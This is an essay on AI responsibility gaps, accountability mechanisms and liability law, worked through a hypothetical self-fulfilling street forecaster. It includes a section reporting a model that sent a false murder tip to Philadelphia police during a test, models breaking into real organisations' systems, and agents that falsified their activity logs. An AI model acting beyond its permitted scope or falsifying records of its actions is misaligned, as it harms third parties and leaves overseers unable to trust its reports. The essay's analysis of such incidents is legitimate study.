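Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier makes real choices, so the officer who sent him into battle doesn't fully control what he does. But the child doesn't understand the moral significance of killing, so it would be wrong to hold him fully responsible. Sparrow thinks that autonomous weapons could likewise become independent enough to weaken the commander's responsibility without becoming responsible themselves.

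Even if responsibility comes in degrees, that doesn't make the street forecaster partly responsible. An older child can deserve some blame, and a machine that was partly a moral agent might too, but it would need some ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The forecaster has no such ability, and would print the same number for Canal Street whether the shops there sold luxury watches or the only affordable food for miles.

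The comparison with children also gives reason to doubt Sparrow's conclusion about the adults. People don't usually think an officer who arms children is less to blame because the children make their own choices. Giving a dangerous task to someone who can't be responsible for it is part of what he did wrong. This is tracing again, and here the earlier choice was clearly bad.

Even if no machine is a moral agent, an organisation might be. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that many philosophers regard companies and states as moral agents, because they can weigh moral considerations and reach decisions that none of their members directly supports. For example, a committee's voting rules might lead the city to publish the list although every official has doubts about some part of the plan. In that case, the city could be to blame even if no official is. Sparrow rules out the programmer, the commander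 and the machine, but that leaves open whether the organisation is responsible.

### Denying the gap, and wanting someone to punish

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology does not create a responsibility gap. In his view, people's practices of holding one another responsible have always been flexible and can adapt to new kinds of agent.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that the idea of a gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, someone can be blamed, and there is no gap.

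Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also think gaps seem to exist because people often imagine a human in the machine's place. Sparrow does this when he points out that a human who bombed surrendering soldiers would face a war crimes charge, and Himmelreich builds the comparison into his definition of a gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that a young child would be a better comparison, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a toddler breaks a vase.

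The argument depends on the claim that blame is fitting in a gap, and someone who believes in gaps can drop that claim. John Danaher did so in 2016, when he described a "retribution gap", a mismatch between people's desire to see someone punished and the absence of anyone who deserves it. This mismatch is coherent, since people often want things they can't have.

Danaher's gap is also wider than the one that worries Königs, because Danaher doesn't think negligence alone justifies punishing someone as retribution. He fears people will lose trust in the legal system if it repeatedly leaves them with no one to punish. Königs replies that courts could still punish careless people to deter others, which might satisfy the public. He sees no need to cater to the desire for retribution itself.

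On Canal Street, the traders could easily direct this desire at the wrong person. They have never met the supplier's engineers, but they all know the loan officer who turned them down. She may be the least powerful person in the chain, and she applied the same rule as every other loan officer in the city.

*Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* examines how victims can make sense of what happened to them. A trader might reasonably feel grief and anger about her losses, even if she comes to accept that nobody wronged her.

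### Meaningful human control

Governments and campaigners widely agree that people should keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, but for a long time nobody had a detailed theory of what this means. Putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person's whole job might be to press a button when a light comes on, with no real opportunity to refuse.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. A weapon that keeps firing at soldiers who have surrendered fails this condition, because the surrender gives its users a decisive reason to stop but doesn't change what the weapon does. The tracing condition requires that people can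 always trace what the system does to at least one person who is involved in designing or operating it and who understands what it can really do.

They adapted these conditions from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is her own and that responds to reasons. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each decision, so a weapon or a car could operate by itself for hours and still be under meaningful human control.

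In 2016 a driver died when his car, in autonomous mode, mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. The car failed the tracking condition because it didn't respond to an obviously relevant fact. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* reviews accidents involving automated vehicles and finds a mismatch between the responsibility people assign to a human and that human's ability to fill the role. A driver who has spent an hour watching a car steer itself may be unable to take over in two seconds, and tracing the crash to such a driver would identify the wrong person.

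The system could have raised Canal Street's number because the street deserved help without making the forecast false, since both 30 and 80 percent would come true. Normally such a change would make a forecast false, which is why the tracking condition seems too demanding for a forecaster. Here accuracy couldn't determine which number to publish, so something else did, perhaps the number on last year's list. The officials had strong reasons to care which number the city published, but those reasons didn't affect the choice.

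The city could meet the tracking condition without publishing anything untrue if officials openly chose among the forecasts that would come true. They might not want to, because they would then be responsible in the ordinary way for whichever street they let fail.

Tracing is also a problem. The supplier's engineers understood the model and the bankers understood lending, but perhaps nobody understood how loans would affect the next forecast and how that forecast would affect the next loans.

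### Gaps in control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) proposed in *The risks of autonomous machines* that the real problem with autonomous machines is a gap in control rather than in responsibility. In their later paper, an agent has a control gap when its actual causal control falls short of "the moral control it should have or emulate". Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine emulates it by behaving as if it had this ability.

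A drunk driver, for example, has a control gap because alcohol makes him more dangerous than any driver should be. A sober driver who crashes because the sun dazzles her has no control gap, even if the crash is just as bad, because the risk she posed was acceptable. The acceptable level of risk can depend on the kind of agent, and people may reasonably demand a lower risk from a machine than from a human driver.

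The people who make a machine's operation possible, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, have a duty to close its control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to do this: turn the machine into a moral agent, give its operators meaningful human control, add safety barriers, or restrict where and how it operates. Nobody knows how to make the street forecaster a moral agent, but the other three methods are available. A limit of ten percentage points on changes to any forecast would be a safety barrier. A rule that banks must visit a street before refusing loans there would restrict how people use the system.

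This approach lets an inspector look for a control gap before anything goes wrong, whereas blame can be assigned only after a case like Canal Street. But she needs to know how much risk is acceptable. Societies have roughly settled how dangerous a driver may be, and they test for it with eyesight charts and breathalysers, but no city has decided how much trade a forecast may move from one street to another.

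*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the existing concept of a responsibility gap is defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps", where we don't know who is responsible, and "control misalignments", where the problem is who has control. The traders would need an investigation to resolve the first and a change in who runs the list to resolve the second.

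In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), the political theorist Elke Schwarz complains that writers on military AI have reduced responsibility to a design requirement or a matter of legal compliance. She sees it as a relation between people, in which someone answers to those an action affects. On her view, responsibility would be incomplete if nobody from the city ever answered to the traders, even if the forecasting system were perfectly engineered.

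### Who is to blame for Canal Street

Each party in the example made free choices based on accurate forecasts, but they differed greatly in what they could foresee and change.

| Party | What it chose | What it could foresee | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | How to train the system | That published forecasts can affect outcomes | The training method and its advice to the city |
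| City | What counts as thriving, and whether to publish | That banks would use the list, but not which streets would suffer | The whole list |
| A bank | How much to rely on the list | That streets without loans lose shops | Its own lending |
| A shopkeeper | Where to rent | That she would do better on a busy street | The location of one shop |

It's hard to find fault with the shopkeeper. She had to earn a living, she had no duty to stay on Canal Street, and her departure made little difference.

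Sparrow anticipated the loan officers' position. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets radar signals and marks each aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire but has to rely on the markings, and Sparrow doubts whether he is responsible if they are wrong. By contrast, a banker who relies on the street forecasts has accurate information, but it is accurate partly because she and others act on it. A small bank could hardly notice this. A bank that makes half of the city's business loans could notice that streets fail after it stops lending there, so it has less excuse for treating the forecast as independent of its own lending.

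The supplier's responsibility depends mainly on what it told the city. Sparrow accepts that if makers disclose a weapon's limitations, responsibility passes to the people who use it anyway. By the same reasoning, the supplier has a good defence if it warned the city about self-fulfilling forecasts, but not if it knew of the problem and advertised only its record of accuracy, since such forecasts accounted for part of that record.

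The city is the most plausible party to blame. It defined thriving, decided to publish the list, and could have withheld some forecasts at random to test whether the list did damage. If it could easily have run this test but never considered it, it may well have been careless, even if it couldn't have foreseen what would happen to Canal Street in particular. If the danger was unforeseeable, or the city tested for it and found nothing, nobody is to blame.

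### Why an empty street is harder than a car crash

When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, investigators can usually identify a moment when the car should have braked, then look for the person whose decision explains why it didn't. Canal Street's decline has no such moment, because it consists of hundreds of refused loans, expired leases and postponed repairs over three years, most of which would look reasonable to an investigator individually.

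It is also unclear what to compare the outcome with. Without the crash, the pedestrian would have walked home, but Canal Street's outcome can be compared with several alternatives. The forecast of 30 percent left the street with a 30 percent chance of thriving, 50 points lower than if the city had published 80 percent. If the chance would have been 45 percent with no list at all, the harm is only 15 points. If the banks would otherwise have bought a cruder but also self-fulfilling private forecast of 25 percent, the city's list raised the street's chance by 5 points. These comparisons measure different things, and the traders and the city will prefer different ones.

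Even if everyone agrees on a comparison, nobody may be able to tell which losses the list caused. Suppose that 70 of 100 streets like Canal Street fail with the list, and 55 would have failed without it. If the low forecasts never save a street that would otherwise have failed, the list caused 15 of the 70 failures, but nobody can tell which 15. A trader on a failed street can show only a roughly one in five chance that the list ruined her. Some of her lost customers also went to traders on Station Road, who are better off and have done nothing wrong.

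Many people also contribute to the harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this "problem of many hands" in 1980, with government officials in mind. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a simple version in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of a chemical into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it. Each person can truthfully say that the lake would have been poisoned without her, so none of the three would be responsible under a test that requires her own action to have made a difference.

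The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose that Canal Street needs credit from at least two of the city's three banks to survive, and all three refuse. The street would still have failed if only one of them had agreed to lend. Van de Poel and Sand suggest a weaker test, which a person passes if their action would make a difference in at least one possible situation. Each bank passes, because its decision would have been crucial if exactly one of the others had agreed to lend. They admit that this test may be too weak. A shopkeeper would also pass if, in some possible situation, one more shop would have saved the street.

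None of this depends much on AI. If a respected statistician had calculated the same numbers by hand, the banks would have refused the same loans and Canal Street would have emptied just as quickly. Königs counts something as a responsibility gap only if the machine's autonomy explains why nobody is responsible, so what happened to Canal Street may not qualify. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term more broadly in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, for a set of problems with several causes, some organisational.

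A bank's blame depends more on what it knew than on whether its own refusal was decisive. In the first year, a bank may not have known that its rivals were using the same list in the same way. After that, the banks could have asked the city whether streets were failing because every bank had stopped lending there at once. A bank that knew this was happening and ignored it deserves some blame, even though it could not have saved the street alone.

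## Accountability when those in charge did not control the outcome

Even if nobody deserves blame for Canal Street, the traders can demand an explanation, and somebody may have a duty to give them one. People often have a duty to explain events they didn't control.

### A duty to explain one's conduct

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain his conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Consulting residents before a decision doesn't count, because the definition covers only what the actor has already done.

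None of these parts requires the actor to have controlled the outcome. The relationship and the obligation usually come with a job, so they exist before anything goes wrong. The actor has to explain his own conduct, such as whom he appointed, what he asked about and what he did when someone warned him. A forum can question and judge that conduct even if the outcome depended mostly on other people. The consequences can be as mild as having to answer questions on television, and Bovens requires only that they be possible.

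The actor needs control over his own conduct, since otherwise he would have nothing to justify. Bovens also mentions a definition by the political scientist Arthur Lupia, under which an agent is accountable to a principal who can exercise control over the agent. In Bovens's terms, this is the forum's control over the actor. A parliament that can dismiss a minister has this kind of control even if the minister controls very little.

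A minister who answers for a department is the clearest example. In Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, civil servants answer to their minister and the minister answers to parliament, even though he has never met most of them. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, resigned within days. He had no control over the junta, and an official inquiry later concluded that the government wasn't to blame for the junta's decision to invade. But he had been in charge of British policy toward Argentina, so Parliament could reasonably ask what his department had known and done. The council can likewise ask the head of the forecasting office what she did to find out how banks were using the list, even if she couldn't have saved Canal Street.

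### Scapegoats and crumple zones

This can look like scapegoating, because an innocent person may lose her job so that everyone else can feel the matter is closed. Bovens partly shares this worry. Outsiders rarely know who did what inside an organisation, so forums usually begin by questioning the person at the top. But he thinks that when a forum decides on punishment, it is fairer to judge each official by her own contribution. For example, a director who orders secret accounts deserves different treatment from a statistician who only collects data.

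In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish named a modern form of scapegoating after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to deal with a confusing situation. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) see a similar danger for data annotators, content moderators and junior operators, whose unseen corrections keep supposedly autonomous systems reliable. These workers can be exposed to liability when those systems fail.

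Whether it is fair to hold someone accountable for an outcome depends mainly on what authority she had beforehand, what information she could get, and how much time she had to act.

| Person | Authority beforehand | Information | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister whose department ignored a safety warning | Could appoint staff and demand reports | Could have asked for the warning | Months |
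| Head of the forecasting office | Could withhold or test forecasts | Could have checked how banks used the list | A year between lists |
| Loan officer who must follow the list | None over the list or the bank's rule | The street's number | Minutes for each application |
| Person in a self-driving car that suddenly returns control | None over the software | A warning light | Two seconds |

The minister and the head of the office have much to explain. The loan officer and the person in the car would be crumple zones if a forum made them answer for the whole outcome. A committee could still ask the loan officer about her own small part, such as whether she told her managers that she was turning away good applicants.

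### Why steering is hard to call to account

Suppose a council committee holds a hearing about Canal Street. A committee investigating a failed military operation could ask to see the order and find out who signed it, but the forecasts contain no order. The head of the forecasting office can truthfully say that she only published probabilities, and the banks can truthfully say that they only used public information.

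The committee then lacks evidence to answer its questions. If a member asks what would have happened under a forecast of 80 percent, nobody can look it up, because the city never published that forecast. Airlines have to fit flight recorders before anyone knows which plane will crash. The city could similarly have created a partial record by withholding some forecasts at random, but it can't do so for past years.

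Deciding whose conduct to judge is also hard. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* that computing makes it easy for nobody to answer for a harm, because many people contribute to a system, people treat bugs as unavoidable and blame the computer, and companies claim to own software while refusing liability for it. Bovens describes how committee members leave before their decisions take effect, so an organisation's conduct comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

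He adds that public bodies face many forums, each with its own standards. On Canal Street, a banking regulator might find every bank's lending prudent, an auditor might find the forecasts accurate and cheap, and a court might find that nobody broke a contract. All three could be right even if none of them had examined how the list and the loans worked together.

Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), uses the term "accountability sink" for something that cuts the link between decision-makers and the people their decisions affect, as a rule book or a computer can. A trader whose bank turns her down complains to the loan officer, who can only tell her that the number was too low. The complaint goes no further, so neither the bank's managers nor the city learn that the number may be doing damage. A hospital's waiting list is also a fixed rule, and it protects the receptionist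 from bribes and threats, but it isn't a sink as long as patients can appeal to someone with the power to change it.

Officials who expect a forum to judge them adjust their behaviour in advance, which is normally a benefit of accountability. But if the council judges the forecasting office only on accuracy, the office has no reason to investigate self-fulfilling forecasts.

### Deciding in advance who has to answer

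Rosenbacke and colleagues want organisations to settle who has authority before anything goes wrong. They define control as belonging to identifiable people or institutions that can step in while it still matters and must answer for it if they don't. By this definition, a tyrant who could stop anything but answered to nobody would not have control. The definition works better as a standard for organisations that oversee AI than as a general account of control.

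They think everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI should publicly answer three questions:

1. Who in the organisation can refuse, and who answers for a decision to go ahead?
2. Who outside the organisation checks such decisions, and what can they do when they disagree?
3. What happens once AI systems build new ones faster than people can check them?

An adequate answer includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stopping procedure that people have used or tested. An organisation that has never stopped anything should admit it.

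The paper's first measure is to name an owner for every consequential decision. Before acting, the organisation records who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Later it adds what happened. If something goes badly wrong, a review judges the decision by what people knew at the time. For the street forecasts, the record might show that an analyst proposed withholding some forecasts as a test and that the head of the office refused because of the cost. The council could question the head about her refusal without proving that it emptied Canal Street.

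Each AI agent would need its own entry, because an agent can keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs. The entry would name an owner, state the agent's purpose in one line, limit its permissions to what that purpose requires, and set a date when the agent stops unless someone renews it.

The second measure is an outside supervisor with the power to halt certain actions. Anthropic has said it will give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but point out that a bank supervisor also has funding the bank can't withdraw and can order the bank to act. They would pay AI supervisors from a pooled fund and let them halt any action on a short, published list, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. These powers would help only if supervisors used them. The Swiss financial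 regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

As a third measure, AI companies would publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, using a review the team had specified beforehand. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and its only review team needs six months for each. After two years, the company will have built six models and the team will have checked three. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for development that continues while questions about earlier systems remain unanswered. They treat the two times as a warning sign and don't claim that any ratio between them is safe, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality.

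### Costs and limits of these proposals

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge many drawbacks. Officials whose names are on decisions may choose whatever is easiest to defend, as a surgeon can keep his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Oversight has fixed costs that are easier for large companies to bear. A supervisor will depend on the company's experts to understand what it sees, and its staff may hope to work for the company later. A company that has signed a contract giving outsiders the power to order a stop can also withdraw from it or move the work abroad, so Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that lasting supervision will require a law. For now they ask companies only to publish their answers, which any company could do on its own.

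There is limited evidence that the measures would work. The paper collects fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to product recalls, and acknowledges that some failed badly. But most are ones people still remember, so the collection can't show how many similar mechanisms achieved nothing. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

A named owner could also become a crumple zone. Rosenbacke and colleagues require the owner to be senior and don't want one person to take the blame for a whole institution's failure. A company under pressure might still choose someone with an impressive title and little power, so a forum would have to check what authority, information and time the owner really had.

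The street forecasts raise a different problem, because separate records may not show a combined effect. Under the paper's proposal, banks would also keep records of who acted on a system's output and who could have overruled it. There might then be hundreds of records for Canal Street, each describing a sensible refusal by a named officer, but none describing what the refusals did together. Someone would have to be responsible for finding out how the list affected the whole city. The head of the forecasting office is the obvious choice, since she can change the list.

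### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, in a test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. The model filled in the site's tip form as though it might have information about a murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them.

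Nobody at Anthropic seems to have chosen that page or that tip, but the company had set up a test that let a model act on random live websites. It was therefore answerable for setting up that test, even though it didn't control the result.

Anthropic explained itself to several forums. Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that company representatives met police officials. Anthropic also briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also describes other incidents and judges that all of them had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic addressed its own conduct as well. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the company thought clearer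 instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures.

The explanation came late. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), and 81 days passed between the tip and the notice. A forum would want to know how long the company took to notice the tip. Anthropic needs better monitoring if it found the tip late, and a stricter duty to report if it found the tip early and waited. Over the summer the company had searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems, but a search for break-ins could easily miss a tip sent through a form on a police website.

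Anthropic chose most of the consequences itself. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations and said it was changing its training. The police criticised the company in public, which was an informal consequence, but they had no evident power to order changes to its tests.

Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which people praise in organisations, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can hold an actor to account. Anthropic showed some of the virtue by reporting a tip that the police had never noticed. The mechanism was weak, because the police could ask questions only after the company chose to tell them.

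An agent register might have prevented the tip, because the owner of the test would have had to justify letting a model submit forms on live websites when it could have practised on copies. Canal Street would still be a harder case, because the traders have no dated form and no single company to question, whereas the police had both.

### Whether an AI system could be accountable

An AI system can already do some of what Bovens requires of an actor. It can describe what it did and answer follow-up questions, and engineers can correct it. Investigators can also test its explanations in a way that no parliament could test a minister's. In a September 2026 assessment of the earlier break-ins, Anthropic described editing the record of an incident to give the model stronger signs that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. If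 a model said it had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, a result like this would be evidence against that explanation.

A system's own account can also be false. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their activity logs, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want a separate monitoring system to record what each agent does. But people also lie to those they answer to, and nobody concludes from this that people can't be accountable.

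A bigger obstacle to holding an AI system accountable is that it is hard to penalise. A manager who could lose her job has a reason to be careful. An AI system today owns nothing, so its owner would pay any fine. Developers can retrain, restrict or withdraw a system, but that doesn't hold it to account any more than repairing a faulty lift holds the lift to account. Retraining would work as a sanction only if the system tried to avoid it, and such a system would have a reason to hide its mistakes.

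The best argument that an AI system could be accountable comes from companies. A company can't feel shame or go to prison, but Bovens counts organisations as actors, and forums often question the organisation because they can't tell which employee did what. An accountable actor therefore doesn't need a mind of its own. However, a company has money to lose, and its managers can hear a forum's judgement and change how the company works. It also remains the same company when its staff leave, whereas an AI model may run as thousands of copies at once, and it is unclear whether the actor would be the model or the particular run that sent the tip. A future system with its own assets, a lasting memory and the authority to change its conduct would be more like a company.

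Medsker and Virmani object that people choose a system's objectives and permissions, and that calling it autonomous after a failure draws attention away from those choices. This is a good reason not to let a system answer in its maker's place, but a weaker one against having both answer, since a civil servant can answer to a minister who still has to answer to parliament. In the Philadelphia case, questioning the model as well might have helped the police understand why it sent the tip, but only Anthropic's staff could decide whether the next test would run on live websites.

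## How the law assigns liability for steering without commands

Even with a full explanation from the city, a trader can recover money for her loss only if a legal rule makes somebody liable for it. Most such rules apply even if nobody gave an order, and few require the defendant to have controlled the outcome. Some depend on a narrower kind of control, such as the power to punish a subordinate or update a product.

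### Whether a later choice breaks the chain

Claimants normally have to prove that the defendant's conduct caused their loss. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law, explains that they must do more than show the loss would not have happened without that conduct. The court must also regard the conduct as the effective cause, and a new, independent event can break the causal link between the two.

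The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of such events in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken. If an ordinary breeze spreads the fire, he has caused the forest to burn down, but if a stranger deliberately pours petrol on the dying flames, the stranger has caused it. In general, a later human act breaks the chain of causation if it is free, deliberate and informed, and a highly abnormal event can also break it. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, found that psychological experiments support both principles.

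In *R v Kennedy* (2007), a man died after injecting himself with heroin that Kennedy had prepared. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man had made a free and informed choice. But some choices are not free enough to rule out liability. In *R v Wallace* (2018), a woman threw acid over her former partner, whose injuries were so severe that he sought euthanasia in Belgium. The Court of Appeal held that a jury could still find that she had caused his death.

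An AI system's output isn't a free human act, so it would break the chain of causation only if it were extraordinary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, lawyers also speak of damage done by the agency of companies, animals and inanimate objects. A court could therefore accept that the system did the damage without excusing the people who used it.

A banker who refuses a loan because of a low forecast makes a free and deliberate choice, though it may not be fully informed if she doesn't know that such forecasts are self-fulfilling. Her choice might protect the city from liability, but there are exceptions. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped while their guards slept and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, although the boys had acted freely, because the guards' job was to prevent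 this.

Another exception covers people who give others a reason to act. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), a company gave a careless and damning reference about a man who had sold its insurance. Another firm read the reference and freely chose not to hire him, but the House of Lords held that the company had owed him a duty of care. A low forecast for a street resembles such a reference, except that the city has no employment relationship with the traders and prepared its forecast carefully.

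The EU's highest court went further in a 2023 data protection case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that a computer-generated credit score can itself be an automated decision about a person if a lender draws strongly on it. The agency couldn't avoid the rules on such decisions just because it only published a probability. The ruling protects individuals, so it wouldn't normally cover a number for a whole street.

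### Liability without control of the particular act

Under vicarious liability, employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Courts once asked whether the employer could tell the worker how to do the job. Today a hospital has to pay for a surgeon's negligence even if no manager could have told her where to cut. But the wrong must be closely connected with the job. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who published his colleagues' payroll data to hurt the company.

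This rule makes one party liable for another's legal wrong, so it doesn't easily extend to an AI system, which is not a legal person and can't commit one. It doesn't help the traders against the banks either, since a loan officer who refuses a risky loan has usually done nothing unlawful.

Liability for dangerous animals is a closer model, because it doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. Under England's Animals Act 1971, a zoo has to pay if its tiger mauls a passer-by, even if a vandal broke open the cage. For species that aren't normally dangerous, such as dogs, the keeper is usually liable only if they knew about the trait that made the particular animal dangerous. By analogy, the city would be more likely to be liable once it knew its forecasts could empty a street.

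Military superiors can face prison for crimes they didn't order, so the conditions are stricter. In the *Čelebići* case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required "effective control", which it defined as the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. The superior must also have known or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures against them. The International Criminal Court acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba on appeal in 2018, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating troops in another country.

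"Effective control" has a narrower meaning when a court decides whether a state is responsible for an armed group's acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had funded, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because nobody had proved that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. A government can therefore steer a war for years without having effective control in this sense.

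### Control as the power to update

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It explicitly counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products placed on the market that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 fixed the error.

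EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. The August 2026 update of *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reported that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so and eight other countries had published bills.

Under the directive, a product is within the "manufacturer's control" if the manufacturer makes or agrees to changes to it, or can supply software updates. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but it loses that defence if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of a safety update, within its control. If the supplier of the street forecaster can send a patch, it controls the forecaster in this sense, even if none of its engineers can explain why Canal Street got 30 percent.

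The preamble to the European Union's directive adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Warnings don't make a defective product safe. An act by a third party, such as a hacker, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works and needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The court must then presume that defect or link unless the defendant proves otherwise.

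A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Countries may drop this defence under certain conditions, and Finland's bill leaves it out. A supplier of self-fulfilling forecasts would struggle to use the defence anyway, because economists have discussed such forecasts for nearly a century.

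### Blaming the machine in California

California's Civil Code section 1714.46 (passed as AB 316) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system autonomously caused the harm. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The section doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't liable before. A claimant must still prove, for example, that the defendant failed to take ordinary care, which the California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists as a duty under existing law. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it. According to the summary in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, they can also point to the fault of others.

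In California, a company can't defend itself by saying that its system acted alone, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the system did. Matthias's case for a responsibility gap relied on a lack of both control and foresight. California's law addresses the lack of control and leaves questions of foresight to the courts.

### Manipulation by objective or effect

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion seriously weakens people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. According to the Act's preamble, nobody needs to have intended the harm. A separate ban covers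 systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

These bans have applied since February 2025. The European Commission and national authorities began wider enforcement of the Act on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Amendments this year delayed a core part of the Act, but not the existing bans. A company that breaks the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the money doesn't go to the victims.

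An honest street forecast isn't a manipulative technique, however strongly it affects lending. A system that publishes 75 percent to keep a street's chance at 70 is more plausibly manipulative, because the published number is false. If the system discovered this method on its own, lawyers could dispute whether the deception was purposeful. Anyone alleging manipulation would also have to show that the five-point error seriously weakened someone's ability to decide.

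### Google's ranking of shopping services

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for using its search results to steer shoppers toward its own price-comparison service. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe how an update to the ranking algorithm had pushed rival services down the page, often by several places. Google also displayed its own service in eye-catching boxes that rivals couldn't use. The EU's General Court rejected Google's challenge to the fine, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024.

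The Commission had to prove that Google dominated online search, and that its conduct departed from normal competition and could harm competition. Shoppers' freedom to scroll down made no difference. The evidence included how much traffic a website loses when it moves down the page. The Powermeter experiment later measured this effect independently.

EU law treats abuse of a dominant position as an objective matter, so the Commission didn't need to prove that Google meant to harm its rivals, although evidence of such intent can support a case. To fine Google, however, the Commission had to find that the company had acted intentionally or negligently. A company meets that condition if it must have been aware that its conduct was anticompetitive, even if it didn't know it was breaking the law.

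### RealPage's recommended rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Its models predict how likely someone is to apply for a flat or a tenant is to renew a lease, and the software uses these predictions to calculate the rent it recommends. The US government sued the company in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025.

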